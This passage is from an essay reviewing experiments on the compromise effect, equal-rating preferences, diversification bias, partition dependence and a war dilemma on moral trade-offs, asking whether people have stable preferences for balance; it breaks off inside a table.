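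Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010), in *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, found choices that fit this reversal. They had 200 students write about either their hopes or their obligations, to put them in a mood to seek benefits or avoid trouble, and then choose among products in eight categories. The compromise effect was usually stronger when both attributes suited the student's mood. For camcorders described by picture quality and zoom, the effect was 50 percentage points among students who had written about hopes and 13 points among those who had written about obligations. For camcorders described by weight and battery life, it was 11 points in the obligations group and −31 points in the hopes group, meaning that an option did worse there when it was in the middle.

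In a later experiment, Levav and colleagues compared attributes that people want more of, such as sunny days, with attributes they want less of, such as rainy days. People tended to compromise when both attributes were good and to choose an extreme when both were bad. The researchers call the second pattern "pick your poison". A general dislike of lopsided outcomes should produce compromise in both cases.

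### A choice that is easy to defend

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. The middle option seems safe because it limits how wrong the choice can be. Suppose a buyer choosing among P, Q and R expects criticism from someone who may care only about speed or only about battery life. P and R could each be 40 points worse than the best choice, but Q is never more than 20 points worse. If O replaces R, P becomes the safest choice. This reasoning gives the same rankings as loss aversion and contextual concavity, but it doesn't assume that people dislike losses as such.

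Simonson predicted that the compromise effect would be stronger among people who expected others to judge their choices, and a pilot study with 147 students supported this. In the main study, Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices from a booklet listing them by name, and promised others confidentiality. The effect was 2.6 percentage points larger in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant at one of the three universities, and Simonson suggests that the instructions made less impression at the other two. The instructions did have some influence in the main study, since the attraction effect was larger among students who expected to be judged.

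Another 100 students rated how others would react to each choice. They thought people would be less likely to criticize the choice of a middle option, but they did not think that choice would be easier to justify. When Simonson asked which person they themselves would criticize, 65 picked someone who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked someone who tends to choose them. Some described the second person as "wishy washy" or as "settling for mediocrity". Fear of criticism may therefore contribute to the effect, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the effect also appeared among students whose choices were confidential.

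### Learning from the menu

A buyer may not know how much memory a laptop should have, but may know that they use a laptop about as much as most people do. If shops stock what people want, the middle model is probably meant for someone like them. *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) showed that fully rational buyers who reason this way can produce the compromise effect. Adding a model at the top of the range raises their estimate of what an ordinary user needs, so they choose a better model than before, even though their tastes are the same.

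Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, worked out what happens when sellers know that buyers draw inferences from the products on offer. Those inferences can still be correct on average, but a firm may benefit from adding an expensive product of excessively high quality, even if it loses money on that product, because the addition raises demand for its other products.

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tested the inference explanation directly. They measured where people thought the available products lay on a line from low price and quality to high price and quality. They used the answers to calculate how much the choice set would change people's choices if inference were the only cause. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories.

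This is strong evidence that people learn from the options in front of them, at least when they are shopping. If this were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear once people know the market. But it persisted when Simonson and Tversky's participants looked through five cameras before choosing, and when Simonson's students knew the full range of calculators on sale. A buyer can know the range without knowing which models are popular, so these tests do not rule out inference entirely. Inference about one's own needs is a less plausible explanation in the perceptual experiments, where the options were not for sale and participants had no tastes to learn about.

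Inference might help explain why Heydari and colleagues found no compromise effect when people allocated ventilators. The patients were not a product range chosen to suit typical buyers, so a patient's middle position did not suggest that they were the right choice. Loss aversion relative to the other options should have applied there as much as elsewhere. However, the researchers did not design the experiment to compare these explanations.

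### Noisy comparisons

People may also be unsure what the options themselves are worth. In *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value* (2016), Howes and colleagues show that when someone has only a rough sense of each option's value and of how the options rank on each attribute, new options can change which of the original ones that person should choose. This happens because each comparison provides some information about the options' values.

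To see how this could favour the middle, suppose someone is choosing between gambles and can see which has the better chance of winning and which has the larger prize, but not by how much. Each chance and each prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two gambles, each better on one attribute, the higher value on each attribute averages ⅔ and the lower averages ⅓, so each gamble is worth ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9 on average. With three gambles, the values average ¾, ½ and ¼. If the gamble with the best chance has the smallest prize, and the one with the worst chance has the largest, each of these two is worth ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 on average. The middle gamble is worth ½ × ½ = 1/4, so it is the best bet.

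The example depends on multiplying the chance by the prize. If value were the sum of the two, all three gambles would be worth 1 on average and the middle one would have no advantage. So a fixed preference for balance can produce a compromise effect if people see the options' ranks more clearly than their scores. The argument that no fixed function can explain the effect depends on people knowing what each option offers. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) reaches a related conclusion about uncertain preferences, deriving some of the standard statistical descriptions of the compromise effect from rational choice under risk.

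Even apparent loss aversion may come from missing information. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, point out that a person may not know what a new job is worth to them but can easily tell that it pays less than their current one. A sensible person would then lower their estimate of the job's value, most sharply around their current salary. In this model, people avoid losses even though gains and losses have equal weight in their true preferences.

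This model predicts that reference points will matter less when people are surer of what things are worth. Dean and colleagues cite experiments in which reference points had weaker effects after experimenters reduced people's uncertainty. Their model deals mainly with reference points and inferior options, so its support for an informational explanation of the compromise effect is indirect. They also accept that real loss aversion may exist alongside the informational kind, and leave measuring how much each contributes to future research.

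### Thinking longer, or following a habit

In Simonson's last study, 21 graduate students thought aloud as they chose. When they chose the middle option, 71 per cent of the transcripts were longer than the median, compared with 32 per cent when they chose another option. Students who chose the middle option were also more likely to say the decision was difficult, and most gave the option's position as their reason, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative".

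Guo's *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction* (2016) offers a theory that fits these results. In this theory, people do not at first know which option they prefer, but they can find out more by thinking about it. The available options affect how worthwhile it is to think, and the extra thinking can change their choices in a way that produces the compromise effect.

*Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect* (Guo, 2022) tested the theory in five experiments with more than 1,000 people. Response time accounted for about half of the compromise effect on average. The size of the effect also changed when Guo limited people's time, had them state their preferences or changed the order of the tasks. Giving people information about the context did not eliminate the effect. The time limits are important because response time alone can't show that deliberation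 causes the effect. A hard choice can both take longer and push people towards the middle option, even if the extra thinking doesn't influence what they choose.

Simonson, Sela and Sood (2017) propose instead that avoiding extremes is largely a habit that people bring to many kinds of choice. If so, the same people should choose middle options for unrelated products, and the tendency might strengthen with practice. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes their evidence. Nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 chose among options for baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars. Young adults took the middle option 41 per cent of the time and older people nearly 61 per cent. In a video game with four such choices, where picking at random would give about 1.3 middle options, children aged seven to eight took an average of 2 and children a year older took 2.5.

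These are shares within single sets of options, so a stable taste for moderate products that grows with age would produce the same results. Another finding points towards such a taste, since people who prefer moderation in life generally also chose more middle options. Earlier research by Simonson and Sela on twins suggests that the tendency is partly inherited, which is hard to reconcile with a purely learned habit. It is also unclear why people who choose the middle option would take longer to decide if the habit were automatic.

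### Error, inference or dislike of sacrifice

Kivetz and colleagues describe a debate over whether the effect is a bias or a rational inference. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters*, treat it as a bias. They had 550 people choose between lotteries and used a statistical model to separate the pull of the middle option from people's underlying attitudes to risk. If the effect is a habit that people would disown on reflection, this approach is right, and the effect is not evidence of how much balance people want. Choosing the middle option for fear of criticism is less clearly an error, because avoiding criticism is a real goal. But that goal concerns the chooser and has little to do with whether balance makes the outcome better.

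If people are learning from the menu or from noisy comparisons, they are responding sensibly to uncertainty. Their choices reflect both their values and their guesses, so better information should shrink the compromise effect. The choices they made with that information would be a better guide to their values, and might or might not favour balance.

Of the explanations, loss aversion comes closest to a real preference for balance, since it may reflect a genuine dislike of sacrifice. But what counts as a sacrifice depends on what else was available. The loss-averse laptop buyer has no preference between P and Q until a third laptop appears, and which one they then prefer depends on whether the third is O or R. A fixed aggregation function therefore cannot represent this preference.

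The evidence about how people choose favours explanations in which they are unsure what they want and work it out by comparing the options. People deliberate for a long time, describe the choice as difficult and choose differently under time limits, which these explanations account for better than an automatic habit does. Zettelmeyer and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the compromise effect to inference, and Guo attributes half of it to deliberation. These estimates come from different experiments and may overlap, since people may be making inferences while they deliberate.

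None of this shows whether the extra thought leads people to what they really value or only to a convenient reason for ending a hard decision. Someone who hates sacrifices would also find these choices hard and take longer to make them. A better test would be to tell people exactly what each option would do for them, give them time to settle their priorities, and then add an extreme option. If the middle option still became more popular, missing information could not be the cause.

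## Experiments with equal ratings and equal splits

Attribute balance is how close an option's ratings are to one another. A phone rated 50 out of 100 for battery life and 50 for sound is balanced whatever else is on sale, whereas the compromise effect depends on the other options in the set. Because a fixed aggregation function can reward attribute balance, consistently favoring equal ratings would be better evidence of a stable preference than favoring middle options. In other experiments, people divide money or choices among several options, and the balanced response is an even split.

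### Equal ratings against the middle position

Chernev's *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* tested the two kinds of balance against each other. In the first experiment, 360 students chose among cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. All the options in a set cost the same, and each had two ratings on the same kind of scale: points for phones, stars for wines and partly filled circles for sunscreens. The table shows the phones' ratings for battery life and sound. Its percentages are averages over all three products.

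| Ratings of the three phones | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 70), (40, 60), (50, 50) | 22.9% | 16.7% | 60.4% |
| (40, 60), (50, 50), (60, 40) | 20.6% | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| (50, 50), (60, 40), (70, 30) | 57.1% | 26.2% | 16.7% |
| (40, 70), (50, 60), (60, 50) | 20.8% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| (50, 60), (60, 50), (70, 40) | 34.0% | 45.1% | 20.8% |

In sets of three, the position of the option with equal ratings made almost no difference to how often students chose it. It received between 57 and 60 per cent of choices in every position. Among students who chose either that option or its neighbour, 74 per cent chose the equal-rated one when it was in the middle and 73.5 per cent when it was at the end. The middle option received 44.4 per cent of choices on average when no option had equal ratings, but only 21.1 per cent when it was next to an equal-rated option.

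Equal ratings could also reverse the compromise effect. When neither of two options had equal ratings, adding a third raised the relative share of the one that became the middle option by 6.1 percentage points. When one of the two had equal ratings and the other became the middle option, the middle option's relative share fell by 8.8 points. When the equal-rated option itself became the middle one, its relative share rose by 9.3 points. Fixed convex preferences predict a fall in the second case, but they do not predict the rise in the third.

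Pairs are a cleaner test because neither option can be in the middle. The equal-rated option took 65.1 per cent of choices in pairs that had one, compared with 54 per cent for the more popular option in pairs that did not. This difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is weak evidence.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Simonson's mouthwash experiment, where a product rated 70 on both attributes received only 17 per cent of choices when it was at the end of its set. Chernev expects equal ratings to matter less when people already know which attribute they care about more. That might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

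A more basic limit is that the ratings of every option in a set added up to the same total. Someone who adds the two ratings is indifferent between (30, 70), (40, 60) and (50, 50), and might choose the last because it looks tidy. Someone who multiplies them strictly prefers (50, 50), as does anyone with an equally weighted CES function that has any curvature, slight or extreme. To distinguish these people, an experimenter would have to offer an equal option with a lower total, such as (50, 50) against (80, 40). The experiment shows that many people lean towards equal ratings when the totals are the same, but not how much of the total they would give up for equality.

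### What people take equal ratings to mean

In Chernev's second experiment, 281 students predicted which cameras, printers, toothpastes and mouthwashes somebody else would choose. Some imagined a person who dislikes risky, extreme decisions, and others imagined a person who likes them. When there were two options, 74.3 per cent of the first group predicted the equal-rated one, compared with 28.2 per cent of the second. When there were three, the figures ranged from 65 to 78 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 33 per cent in the second.

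These are predictions about an imagined person, so they show that students regard equal ratings as the cautious choice, but not that the students want equal ratings themselves. When Chernev asked which option was the safe or compromise one, 65.5 per cent named the equal-rated option at the end of the set and 20.1 per cent named the one in the middle. One student explained that "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong", and another wrote "ratings are identical, no sacrifices made". But choosing a camera rated (50, 50) over one rated (30, 70) sacrifices 20 points of reliability.

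When no option had exactly equal ratings, people still most often named the one with the closest ratings as the compromise. Given toothpastes rated (30, 90), (40, 80) and (50, 70), or a similar set with the higher rating first, 51 per cent named the option with the closest ratings and 35.6 per cent named the middle one.

The third experiment suggests that this perception is easy to change. All 133 students judged which product was least extreme, but some first did a short exercise meant to make them compare products one attribute at a time. They saw phones rated (70, 50), (80, 40) and (90, 30) and said which would suit a person who cared only about battery life, one who cared only about sound and one who cared about both equally. In the later sets with an equal-rated option at the end, 46.3 per cent of these students named the middle option as least extreme, compared with 19.1 per cent of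 the others.

People who compare each product's two ratings notice which product has equal ratings, while people who compare all the products on battery life and then on sound notice which product is in the middle. A stable preference for balanced outcomes should not depend on whether people read a table by row or by column. Besides directing students' attention, the exercise may also have taught them that the middle phone suits someone who cares equally about both attributes.

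### Balance as a reason to give

People may choose options with equal ratings because those choices are easy to defend. Chernev (2005, *Context Effects without a Context*) tested this by having 429 students choose among music players and handheld organisers, and telling some that they would have to justify their choices. The equal-rated option was again popular, receiving 51.8 per cent of choices when it was in the middle of the set and 53.1 or 63.3 per cent when it was at one of the ends.

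Students who had to justify their choices thought the equal-rated option was the easiest to defend. When it was in the middle, 75 per cent of them said so, but only 51.7 per cent chose it. Some of them evidently thought balance was a good argument for an option they did not choose.

Having to justify their choices had a smaller effect on what people chose. In sets with an equal-rated option at one end, the share choosing the option at the other end fell from 19.4 to 8.7 per cent when people had to justify their choice. The other two options, which were easier to defend, gained share, but the test of whether equal ratings changed the effect of justification on compromise was not significant.

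A second experiment gives firmer evidence about pairs. In it, 207 students chose among cameras, toothpastes, printers and mouthwashes. When they had two options, they chose the equal-rated one 72.6 per cent of the time. Equal ratings also prevented the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product raises the share of the product it is inferior to. That share rose by about 11 percentage points when there was no equal-rated option, but fell by 3.5 points when there was one, a change that was not significant. Of the students who chose the equal-rated option and had to explain why, 54.7 per cent mentioned balance or compromise, compared with 4.3 per cent of those who chose something else.

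Equal ratings can make choices steadier, at least when people would otherwise look to the other options for guidance. But people may settle a difficult choice with a reason that doesn't reflect their values. Chernev proposes that equal ratings persuade people because the argument for them doesn't depend on a person's tastes. If so, equal ratings matter most to people who are unsure what they want.

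### All-rounders and specialists

Shops more often describe products by their benefits than with two scores. One toothpaste might be sold to prevent cavities, another to whiten teeth and a third to do both. Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, asked 227 students to rate such products on a nine-point scale. When all three were available, the specialists in the first benefit averaged 7.59 on that benefit and the all-rounders averaged 6.21, even though both descriptions stated it in the same words. When that specialist was missing, the all-rounders' average was 7.24.

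Chernev's explanation is that people expect the options in a set to be about equally good overall. If one product seems to do everything, they assume it does each thing less well and rate it lower. A higher price weakens this assumption because it gives the product a visible drawback.

In a second experiment, with 74 students, all-rounders received 54.1 per cent of choices when every product cost the same and 74.3 per cent when the all-rounders cost more than the specialists. The students' own ratings suggest a simpler explanation than a preference for balance. At equal prices, they rated the all-rounders 5.99 and 6.14 on the two benefits, a total of 12.13, while the two kinds of specialist totalled 10.26 and 10.33. A person who just added up these ratings would choose the all-rounder unless they gave one benefit more than about 70 per cent of the weight.

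The markdown also matters for experiments on values. If a researcher describes one policy as good for health and another as good for both health and freedom, people may assume that the second does less for health. Their choices would then reflect both their attitude to balance and their guess about facts the description left out.

### Why the ratings need a shared scale

People can see that two ratings are equal only if they are on comparable scales. Chernev's experiments always used the same scale for both attributes, and Chernev argues in the 2004 paper that the effect should weaken when the scales have different ranges, such as 100 points and 7 points, or different units, such as megabytes and inches. None of the paper's three experiments tested this directly, but it is plausible because there is no obvious sense in which 20 hours of battery life equals 50 points for sound.

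A shared scale does not solve the problem if its calibration is arbitrary. Suppose a stricter reviewer takes 20 points off every battery rating. Phones rated (40, 60), (50, 50) and (60, 40), with battery first, become (20, 60), (30, 50) and (40, 40). The third phone now has equal ratings, although all three work as before. If buyers favor equal ratings, many will switch from the second phone to the third, whereas buyers with fixed preferences between the phones themselves will choose the same one under either reviewer.

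Equal ratings can be informative, for example when both scales are percentiles. A phone rated (50, 50) is then better than half the market on each attribute, and a buyer might reasonably want to avoid a phone that is far below average on either. But a percentile depends on which other phones are on the market, so this version of balance also changes when the comparison group does.

Values such as health, freedom and honesty have no common unit, so whether their scores are equal depends on the scales the researcher chooses. People who prefer an outcome with scores of 50, 50 and 50 may therefore be responding partly to the matching numbers. Researchers could test this by showing the same outcomes on several scales or describing them in words. If the numbers drove the preference, people would switch to whichever outcome had equal scores on the new scales instead of choosing the same outcome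 again.

### Choosing several things at once

People who choose several things can achieve balance by mixing them, even if none of them is balanced. They tend to mix a lot. Diversification bias is the tendency to spread choices more evenly than one's own preferences justify. Research on it goes back to Simonson in 1990 and Daniel Read and George Loewenstein in 1995.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, describe Read and Loewenstein's main result: people picked a variety when they chose three days' snacks in advance, but tended to stick with their favourite when they chose separately on each of three consecutive days. Read and Loewenstein suggested that people treat choices made together as a package, and that the obvious way to fill a package is to choose a variety, while the obvious approach to a single choice is to take the best item.

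Suppose someone's favourite snack is worth 10 to them, their second favourite 7 and their third 5. Three of the favourite are worth 30 and one of each is worth 22, unless repetition makes the favourite less enjoyable. If it does, the person should also want to switch snacks when choosing day by day, but people mostly did not. A stable preference for a varied week should produce similar choices whether people choose all at once or day by day.

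Choosing some variety in advance may still be sensible. A person who orders three identical snacks and then stops liking them is left with three snacks they don't want, and a mixed order reduces that risk. But this is caution about future tastes, and has little to do with wanting variety for its own sake.

As with the bottles of orange juice, opposite extremes can add up to the same total as moderate items. But Liu, Lamberton and Haws (2020) conclude in *The Aggregated Extremes Effect* that people do not find all ways of putting together a balanced bundle equally appealing.

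The simplest way to spread money is to divide it equally among the available options. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that some savers in retirement plans do this, and that the share they hold in stocks depends strongly on how many of the funds on offer are stock funds. These savers' portfolios look balanced, but the mix of assets depends on whoever chose the plan's funds.

### Splitting a category in two

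An even split depends on how many categories there are. In an example adapted from Tannenbaum and colleagues, a saver who divides $900 equally between stocks and bonds puts $450 in each. The table shows what happens when the saver's employer splits one category into domestic and international funds.

| Categories on the form | Total in stocks | Total in bonds | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
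| Stocks; bonds | $450 | $450 | 50% |
| Domestic stocks; international stocks; bonds | $600 | $300 | 67% |
| Stocks; domestic bonds; international bonds | $300 | $600 | 33% |

Splitting one of n categories in two raises its total share under an even split from 1/n to 2/(n + 1). This matters even if people follow the rule only partly. Suppose a saver wants 70 per cent in stocks but chooses a figure halfway between that and an even split. The saver would put 68 per cent in stocks on the second form and 52 per cent on the third. A researcher who saw only one of the forms would misjudge what the saver wants.

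Partition dependence is the tendency for choices to vary with how options are grouped. Williams and colleagues (2020) attribute it to diversification bias, which leads people to spread their choices over arbitrary groups as well as individual options. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods and chose items from menus.

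Their first study asked students at Duke University how to distribute financial aid across family income brackets. Another had people divide donations between local and international charities. PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), which contains reviews of a plan to repeat three of the studies, describes a two-stage version of the charity task. The stages matter because they change what an even split means. With four local charities and one international one, for example, an even split over all five would give the international charity 20 per cent, but first splitting the money evenly between local and international causes would give it 50 per cent.

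In the fifth study, which used wine, partition dependence was weaker among people with more expertise, which suggests that knowledge reduces it. But one reviewer of the replication plan objected that the number of bottles a person had bought was a poor measure of expertise, and that the original analysis discarded the data of people who chose certain combinations of wines. The reviewer also criticised the statistical test used on the percentages in the allocation studies. These objections bear more on the size of the effect and the role of expertise than on whether partition dependence exists.

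Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the financial aid task with a different group, at a liberal arts college where financial aid had recently been debated, so participants might have had stronger views of their own. The researchers still found clear partition dependence, and found it again in a second experiment, which tested whether revealing the study's design and the arbitrariness of the brackets would reduce the effect.

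Partition dependence does not occur with every kind of grouping. In three experiments, adults' choices showed no such effect when experimenters distributed the same varieties of candy across bowls in different ways. People may need to see the groups as meaningful categories for the effect to occur, and they might not see bowls of candy that way.

Grouping can also influence people when they must choose a single option and can't split evenly. Tannenbaum and colleagues gave 299 people a choice of six charities, three for animals and three for the environment. When the menu listed the animal charities separately and put the environmental ones on a single line, 85.4 per cent chose an animal charity, compared with 52.9 per cent when the grouping was reversed. Across charities, films, books and magazines, listing items separately raised their combined share of choices by an average of 36 percentage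 points.

A preference for even splits cannot explain this. In later experiments, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people took the grouping as a sign of what others usually choose. This kind of inference also seems to contribute to the compromise effect, and it could explain part of partition dependence in allocation tasks too. For example, a person who sees three lines for stocks and one for bonds may conclude that most people hold mainly stocks.

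For human values, the list of value dimensions corresponds to the fund list. Someone who divides their attention equally among health, freedom and honesty gives each a third. If the list has separate entries for physical and mental health, an even split gives health half and the other two a quarter each.

The same thing happens to an aggregation function with equal weights. Under the Nash product, an outcome with 50 for health and 50 for freedom scores higher than one with 100 and 20, by 2,500 to 2,000. If health is split into physical and mental health, each with the old health score, the products become 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 and 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000, so the lopsided outcome scores higher. Giving physical and mental health half the original weight each restores the first ranking, but someone has to recognise that the two belong together. The minimum rule ranks the balanced outcome higher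 in both cases, because duplicating a score does not change the lowest score.

### When people choose the extremes

In some conditions, people avoid the middle option. John Gourville and Dilip Soman examined this in three studies, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Consumers Go to Extremes* summarises. They call options aligned if they offer more or less of the same things, such as computers with slower or faster processors. Non-aligned options offer different things, such as one car with four-wheel drive and another with leather seats and a sunroof.

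People tended to choose something in the middle as the number of aligned options grew, but moved towards either the most basic model or the fully loaded one as the number of non-aligned options grew. Gourville's explanation is that people cannot decide which features they will want and fear choosing the wrong ones, so, in Gourville's words, they say "Give me the basic version or give me everything." Having to justify the decision made the extremes more attractive, whereas in Simonson's and Chernev's experiments justification was supposed to favour compromise or balance.

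*Overchoice and Assortment Type*, an earlier paper by Gourville and Soman, defines an aligned set as one where choosing requires trade-offs only within a single attribute, such as paying more for a faster processor. Most conflicts between values are non-aligned because they require trade-offs between different things, such as health and honesty. If the pair's results carry over, adding mixed options to a difficult choice between values could push people away from mixtures.

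But these extremes treat the features equally, unlike (100, 20), because the basic car has none of the extra features and the fully loaded car has all of them. The cars in between have some features and lack others, so people who avoid them may be avoiding uneven products as well as the middle of the price range. The finding is therefore evidence against a general preference for middle options, but it doesn't show that people like sacrificing one value for another. The title of *Seemingly More Extreme* also describes the options that larger sets shift people towards as "objectively, but not subjectively" more extreme, so these people may not think of themselves as seeking extremes.

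Levav and colleagues provide evidence of a preference for options that really are lopsided. Their first experiment put students in a mood to seek benefits or avoid trouble. The middle position made an option less popular in 15 of 32 tests when the attributes did not suit the students' mood, but in only 4 of 32 when they did.

A follow-up with 489 people used phone plans, credit cards and frequent flyer programmes, and added a condition in which only one of the two attributes suited the mood. When both attributes suited it, being in the middle raised an option's relative share by 9 to 43 percentage points. When neither did, being in the middle lowered the share by 17 to 51 points. Results in the mixed condition mostly fell in between. People choosing among the same kind of product could compromise or do the opposite, depending on which attributes described it and what they had just been writing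 about.

The experiment that compared sunny days with rainy days came closer to holding the outcomes fixed. In it, 116 undergraduates saw the options described by either their good attributes or their bad ones. A seven-day holiday with three sunny days is the same as one with four rainy days, so a fixed aggregation function should give both descriptions the same value. The table shows the percentage-point change in an option's relative share when that option was in the middle.

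| Choice | Good attributes | Bad attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 49 | 33 |
| Medical treatment | −14 | −45 |
| Credit card | −20 | −31 |
| Graduate programme | 14 | 21 |
| Apartment | 39 | 30 |
| Health insurance | 5 | −4 |
| Snack | 6 | −3 |

The compromise effect was larger with good attributes in six of the seven cases. Its simple average was about 11 points for good attributes and zero for bad ones, so describing the options negatively removed the effect overall but did not make people generally prefer extremes. For holidays and apartments, people still favoured the middle when both attributes were bad.

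People moved away from the middle under both descriptions of medical treatment, the category closest to a conflict between basic values. These descriptions were not exact opposites, because one paired restful nights with days fit enough for a run and the other paired sleepless nights with painful injections. Each figure is also based on the choices of fewer than 40 people, since the 116 students were spread over six groups.

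## Experiments on trade-offs between moral values

Most of the choices discussed so far involved products, which raise few moral questions. The standard moral dilemma, the trolley problem, cannot show whether people want balance because it has only two options: sacrifice one person to save five, or let the five die. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed a dilemma that allows compromise.

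### The war dilemma

Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win against country B. A can fight B's army with conventional weapons, which will kill many soldiers on both sides and almost no civilians. It can bomb B's cities, which will kill civilians but force a surrender before many soldiers die. It can also combine the two. The table shows one scenario, in millions of lives.

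| Civilians sacrificed | Soldiers killed | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Participants saw only the death counts and chose the combination that felt morally right. Sacrificing all 4 million civilians minimizes total deaths. The researchers count the three options between the extremes as compromises.

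Each participant answered 21 such scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the exchange rate ranged from 1.17 to 7 soldiers saved for each civilian sacrificed. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, as a trolley problem does.

The researchers also varied whether the civilians supported the war and whether the soldiers had volunteered. All 1,745 participants answered the 21 scenarios in a baseline framing, where the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, and again in one other framing. The second framing changed the civilians to supporters of the war for 845 participants and the soldiers to volunteers for the other 900. The researchers recruited the participants, all American adults, online in 2016 and paid them $1 for about 15 minutes.

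### How often people compromised

Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of their two framings. The table shows the percentages for each framing, which for some framings add up to 101 because of rounding.

| | Civilians supported the war | Baseline | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 57 | 64 | 47 |
| Always spared all the civilians | 9 | 14 | 36 |
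| Always saved all the soldiers | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| Switched between the two extremes | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Participants who compromised did so 58 per cent of the time when they could. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50 per cent, not much lower, because the longer lists consist mostly of intermediate options. Across the baseline framing as a whole, participants chose an intermediate option only about 37 per cent of the time when one was available.

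In each framing, though, 85 per cent of the people who compromised did so at least three times, so the compromises were not just slips. The options also put compromise at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers rounded the soldiers' deaths up to a whole million. For instance, a compromise that would have killed 2.5 million soldiers as a half-and-half mixture of the extremes was listed as killing 3 million. Someone who gave each group's lives a fixed weight and added them up would never strictly prefer a compromise, so people who repeatedly chose one were giving something up for it. This is better evidence of a preference for mixtures than the products with equal totals could provide.

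A small follow-up suggests that people may not hold these judgements firmly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave one five-option version of the dilemma to 62 US military cadets who had worked with a human or robot advisor for three months. At first, 61 per cent chose one of the three intermediate options, compared with the 60 per cent expected from random choice. The advisor then recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the advisor recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended up back at their original answer. Robots and humans were about equally persuasive. The advice contained no new facts about the war, so nearly half the cadets changed how they balanced the two groups because an advisor had emphasized one of them.

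### Testing the choices for consistency

Guzmán and colleagues used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether each person's answers could come from a single ranking of outcomes. GARP rules out any chain of choices that ranks one outcome above another and also ranks the second at least as high as the first.

Each pair of numbers here gives the millions of civilians spared and the millions of soldiers saved. One scenario offered (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and another offered only (1, 0) and (0, 4). A violation arises if someone chooses (0, 3) in the first scenario and (1, 0) in the second.

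- Choosing (0, 3) ranks it at least as high as (1, 1), which is better than (1, 0) because a million more soldiers survive. So (0, 3) ranks above (1, 0).
- Choosing (1, 0) ranks it at least as high as (0, 4), which is better than (0, 3). So (1, 0) ranks above (0, 3).

This person sacrificed 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers, but refused to sacrifice 1 million civilians to save 4 million soldiers.

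A participant could commit up to 152 violations in the 21 scenarios, and random answers produce a median of 61. The median participant committed none. In the baseline framing, 71 per cent of participants had no violations, compared with 77 to 78 per cent in the other two. The researchers also simulated participants by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that scenario. The simulated participants had the same average response to the exchange rate as real people, but a median of 45 violations in the baseline framing, so a sensible response to the exchange rate does not fully explain why real participants had so few.

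The headline figures include people who always chose the same extreme and therefore could not violate GARP. They account for 31 of the 71 percentage points in the baseline framing. Among people who compromised, 58 to 64 per cent had no violations, depending on the framing, and about 90 per cent had seven or fewer. This is still a high level of consistency, since only 39 per cent of perfectly consistent sets of baseline answers remained free of violations when the researchers changed one answer in each at random.

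But people can choose consistently without preferring balance. Guzmán and colleagues list convex preferences among the assumptions behind their test, yet the example above needed only the assumption that more survivors are better. A person who ranked outcomes by the sum of the squares of the two numbers would have strongly non-convex preferences and always choose an extreme, but would still pass the test perfectly. The evidence for convexity comes from the compromises participants chose.

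Passing the test also doesn't rule out a habit of choosing the middle option. In these scenarios, an inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, although the researchers argue that no such rule can. The rule is to always choose the middle line of the list or, if two lines share the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. This produces 15 compromises and no violations. It works because the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved is highest around the middle of each list, so the rule gives the same answers as the Nash product with a tie-breaker.

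The change of framing is a better test of that explanation. Someone who follows the middle-line rule gives the same answers regardless of who was willing to fight, but 78 per cent of participants changed at least one answer. Another 21 per cent chose the same extreme every time, so only about 1 per cent could have followed the rule exactly. Most people's answers also changed in a sensible direction. In 69 per cent of cases, the participant never spared more civilians because the civilians supported the war, and never saved more soldiers because the soldiers had volunteered. Some people may still have started near the middle and moved a line or two towards the less willing group. The experiment cannot easily distinguish this habit from a stable preference.

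### What an elasticity near 2 means

To estimate how much balance people wanted, Guzmán and colleagues averaged the answers to each scenario in each framing. They fitted a CES function to the 63 averages, with one weight on civilians and one elasticity of substitution (σ) for each framing.

The elasticity determines how the best choice responds to the exchange rate. If r is the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed and α is the weight on civilians, the function is highest when the share of soldiers saved is:

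(1 − α) / (1 − α + α r^(1−σ))

With equal weights, this gives the following shares.

| Rule | σ | r = 1.17 | r = 2 | r = 7 |
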